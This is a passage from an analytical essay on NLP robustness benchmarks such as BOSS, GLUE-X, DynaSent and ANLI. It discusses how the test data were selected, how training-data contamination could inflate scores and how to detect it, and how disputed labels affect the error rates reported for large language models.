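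How each team chose its test data helps explain why the suites disagree. Yuan and colleagues selected datasets where the fine-tuned T5's performance dropped sharply, which puts T5 at a disadvantage but not GPT-3.5-turbo. The adversarial items in DynaSent and ANLI also targeted earlier fine-tuned models. On GLUE-X's ordinary reviews, fine-tuned models already did well, so the prompted models had little room to do better.

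Selection can't be the full explanation, because Calderon and colleagues did not choose their domains for difficulty and still found that prompted models often beat fine-tuned ones on new domains. GPT-3.5-turbo also led by 18 points on SemEval and 27 on SearchQA, neither of which was adversarially collected.

The GLUE-X results also help to separate difficulty from fragility on grammatical acceptability, where ELECTRA-large did worst, losing 36.5 points between the source and the exam sentences. GPT-3.5-turbo, which Yang and colleagues had not fine-tuned on either set, lost 24.2 points, falling from 54.99 to 30.77. Harder sentences or different labels could therefore account for about two-thirds of ELECTRA-large's loss.

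### What the models may already have read

All of these comparisons assume that the test items were not in the prompted models' training data. Yang and colleagues say they do not know whether the OpenAI models were trained on the GLUE-X datasets, and advise readers to treat the scores only as a reference. Yuan and colleagues say it is unclear which datasets are out of distribution for models trained on huge public collections of text. Researchers know the source data in a fine-tuning experiment, but nobody outside the company can identify it when a developer does not disclose its training data.

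Contamination means that test items, or close copies of them, were in the training data. It is most harmful when the labels were there too. If a model remembers the labels of a share $c$ of the items and has accuracy $a$ on the rest, its score is

$$c + (1-c)\,a$$

Suppose that, without leaked labels, GPT-3.5-turbo would have done no better on DynaSent than the fine-tuned model, so that $a$ is 47.38%. To score 74.46%, it would need to have memorized the labels of about 51% of the sentences, so a small leak could not produce its lead.

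A second kind of leak, from DynaSent's more than 93,000 labelled training sentences, would be harder to notice. A language model trained on them could learn how DynaSent's annotators used the word "neutral" without memorizing any test items. It would in effect be a target-trained model, so its score would no longer show that the labels can be worked out without instruction.

MNLI is older and far more widely used than DynaSent, but GPT-3.5-turbo scored below 70 on it in BOSS and only 72.25 in GLUE-X. The model should have done better if it had memorized the labels of popular datasets wholesale. This evidence is indirect, and it doesn't rule out a leak of DynaSent in particular.

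SearchQA takes its questions from an archive of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and the model is supposed to find the answers in web pages retrieved by Google. A large language model may already know many of them. That knowledge is useful and not necessarily contamination, but a high score is then weak evidence of how well the model reads unfamiliar passages.

Researchers can look for contamination in several ways:

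- If the developer publishes the training text, they can search it for the test items.
- If they can obtain the probabilities that the model assigns to text, they can compare the test items in their published order with the same items shuffled. A model that never trained on the file has no reason to favour the published order.
- They can enter the first half of an item and check whether the model completes it word for word.
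- They can reword the items and see whether the score falls.

*MERGE* (2025) takes the last approach with NLI, replacing small expressions in existing items. It reports that models correctly classified 97% of the variants of items they had originally got right, so their success did not depend much on the exact words. However, rewording would not reveal whether a model had learned a dataset's labelling habits from its training set, and searching for exact copies would miss translations and paraphrases.

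Yuan and colleagues argue that the only confirmed shift for these models is one of time, and they call for tests built from data released after a model's training data were collected. Text written after that point cannot have been in the training data, so evaluators don't need access to the developer's files. But the same test can't be relied on for the next model, which may have trained on it.

New text differs from old text in other ways, so a lower score on it would not prove contamination. To test for contamination more directly, a team could collect new DynaSent sentences with the original procedure, as Miller and colleagues did for SQuAD, and test both a large language model and a smaller model known not to have seen the original or the new sentences. If the smaller model scored the same on both sets and the large one did worse on the new sentences, contamination would be the likely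 reason.

Some later studies have assumed that a dataset is unfamiliar to the model. In *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models*, Yang, Tab and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 2 and Mixtral on 300 product reviews from the Indian retailer Flipkart and 100 medical cases, and explicitly assumed that both datasets were out of distribution for these models. But Flipkart reviews are public, and GLUE-X had already used them as a test set.

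*aiXamine* (2025), a platform for testing the safety of language models, avoids the need for a second dataset. It uses 9,592 sentences rewritten in unusual styles, for example with "doth" in place of "do". A rewritten sentence should keep its meaning and therefore its label, which removes most of the risk of a label mismatch. However, the style may not be new to the model, since a large collection of English text will contain plenty of archaic writing.

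### Wrong answers and disputed labels

ANLI could still distinguish between models in 2024. *Lost in Inference* (2024) tested models as large as Llama 3.1 405B, and none scored above 70% on it. Of the NLI benchmarks in that study, ANLI left the clearest room for improvement. In the earlier BOSS experiments, T5-large had scored 36 on ANLI and text-davinci-003 had scored 48. The comparison is rough because the set-ups differed, but the weakness had clearly shrunk, though not disappeared.

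The ranking of models on such a test also depends on its mix of items. Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) studied ANLI and three other benchmarks in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* and found that models tend to succeed and fail on the same groups of items, most likely because they share weaknesses. If a benchmark contains many items from one such group, that group strongly affects the average.

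Ailem and colleagues therefore recalculated the averages with different weights, for example by counting only one representative item from each group. Scores shifted by as much as 10%, and models moved by up to five places out of 14. The five-place move must have been on CommonsenseQA, the only one of the four benchmarks on which they compared 14 models, so ANLI's ranking may be steadier. They also point out that different uses of NLI involve different kinds of text, so no single set of weights is correct for all of them.

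*Lost in Inference* also examined whether the remaining errors were really errors. It looked at items the largest models got wrong in ChaosNLI, where 100 people labelled each item, and found at least some ambiguity in every one. In some cases, the model was marked wrong for not matching MNLI's official label even though people disagreed about the right answer. Models also got credit for matching official labels that were open to dispute.

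*MERGE* found a similar pattern. Every model it tested misclassified the same 30 items from SNLI and MNLI, and annotators had disagreed widely on 66% of them. In one, the premise is that a man and a woman sign copies of books for people, and the hypothesis is that two people sign copies of their latest novel. Three of five annotators chose "entailment", presumably because people usually sign books they have written. But the premise doesn't specify that the book is their latest, so "neutral" is just as defensible.

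Extending this finding to ANLI would be a mistake. ChaosNLI relabels items from older datasets such as MNLI and includes none from ANLI. The expert who checked ANLI for Nie and colleagues flagged only 3–4% of its items as ambiguous or debatable. If that is about right, a model that scores 70% is plainly wrong on at least 26% of the items. A hundred annotators might disagree more often than one expert expects, but they would have to disagree very often to explain most of the errors. Disputed labels may account for much of what the best models still get wrong on SNLI and MNLI, but most of the errors on ANLI in 2024 were probably real mistakes by the models.

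Even these results are now out of date. The prompted models' scores on DynaSent and GLUE-X are from 2023, as are the HANS scores that Gupta and colleagues collected from fine-tuned models. The 70% ceiling on ANLI comes from models released in 2024 or earlier. Citing these figures as weaknesses of language models in 2026 would repeat the mistake that Bowman complained about. High scores from newer models would also need careful interpretation, because all of these test sets have been public for years and may have appeared in the models' training data.

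### How recent surveys describe BOSS

Two surveys from 2025 describe BOSS as a test of large language models without mentioning these difficulties. *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (2025) explains in one sentence that BOSS takes models trained on one distribution and tests them on data from others. That fits the experiments with T5, but nobody trained GPT-3.5-turbo on Amazon reviews for the test, and its real training distribution is unknown.

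*Robustness in Large Language Models* repeats the rule for choosing targets and takes a large drop in a source-trained model's score as evidence of a challenging shift. It also recommends the gap between source and target scores as a measure of the generalization lost to the shift. Neither passage mentions that harder text or different labels can widen the same gap. The survey also lists ANLI, DynaSent and WANLI as out-of-distribution benchmarks in their own right, although whether a dataset is out of distribution depends on what the model was trained on.
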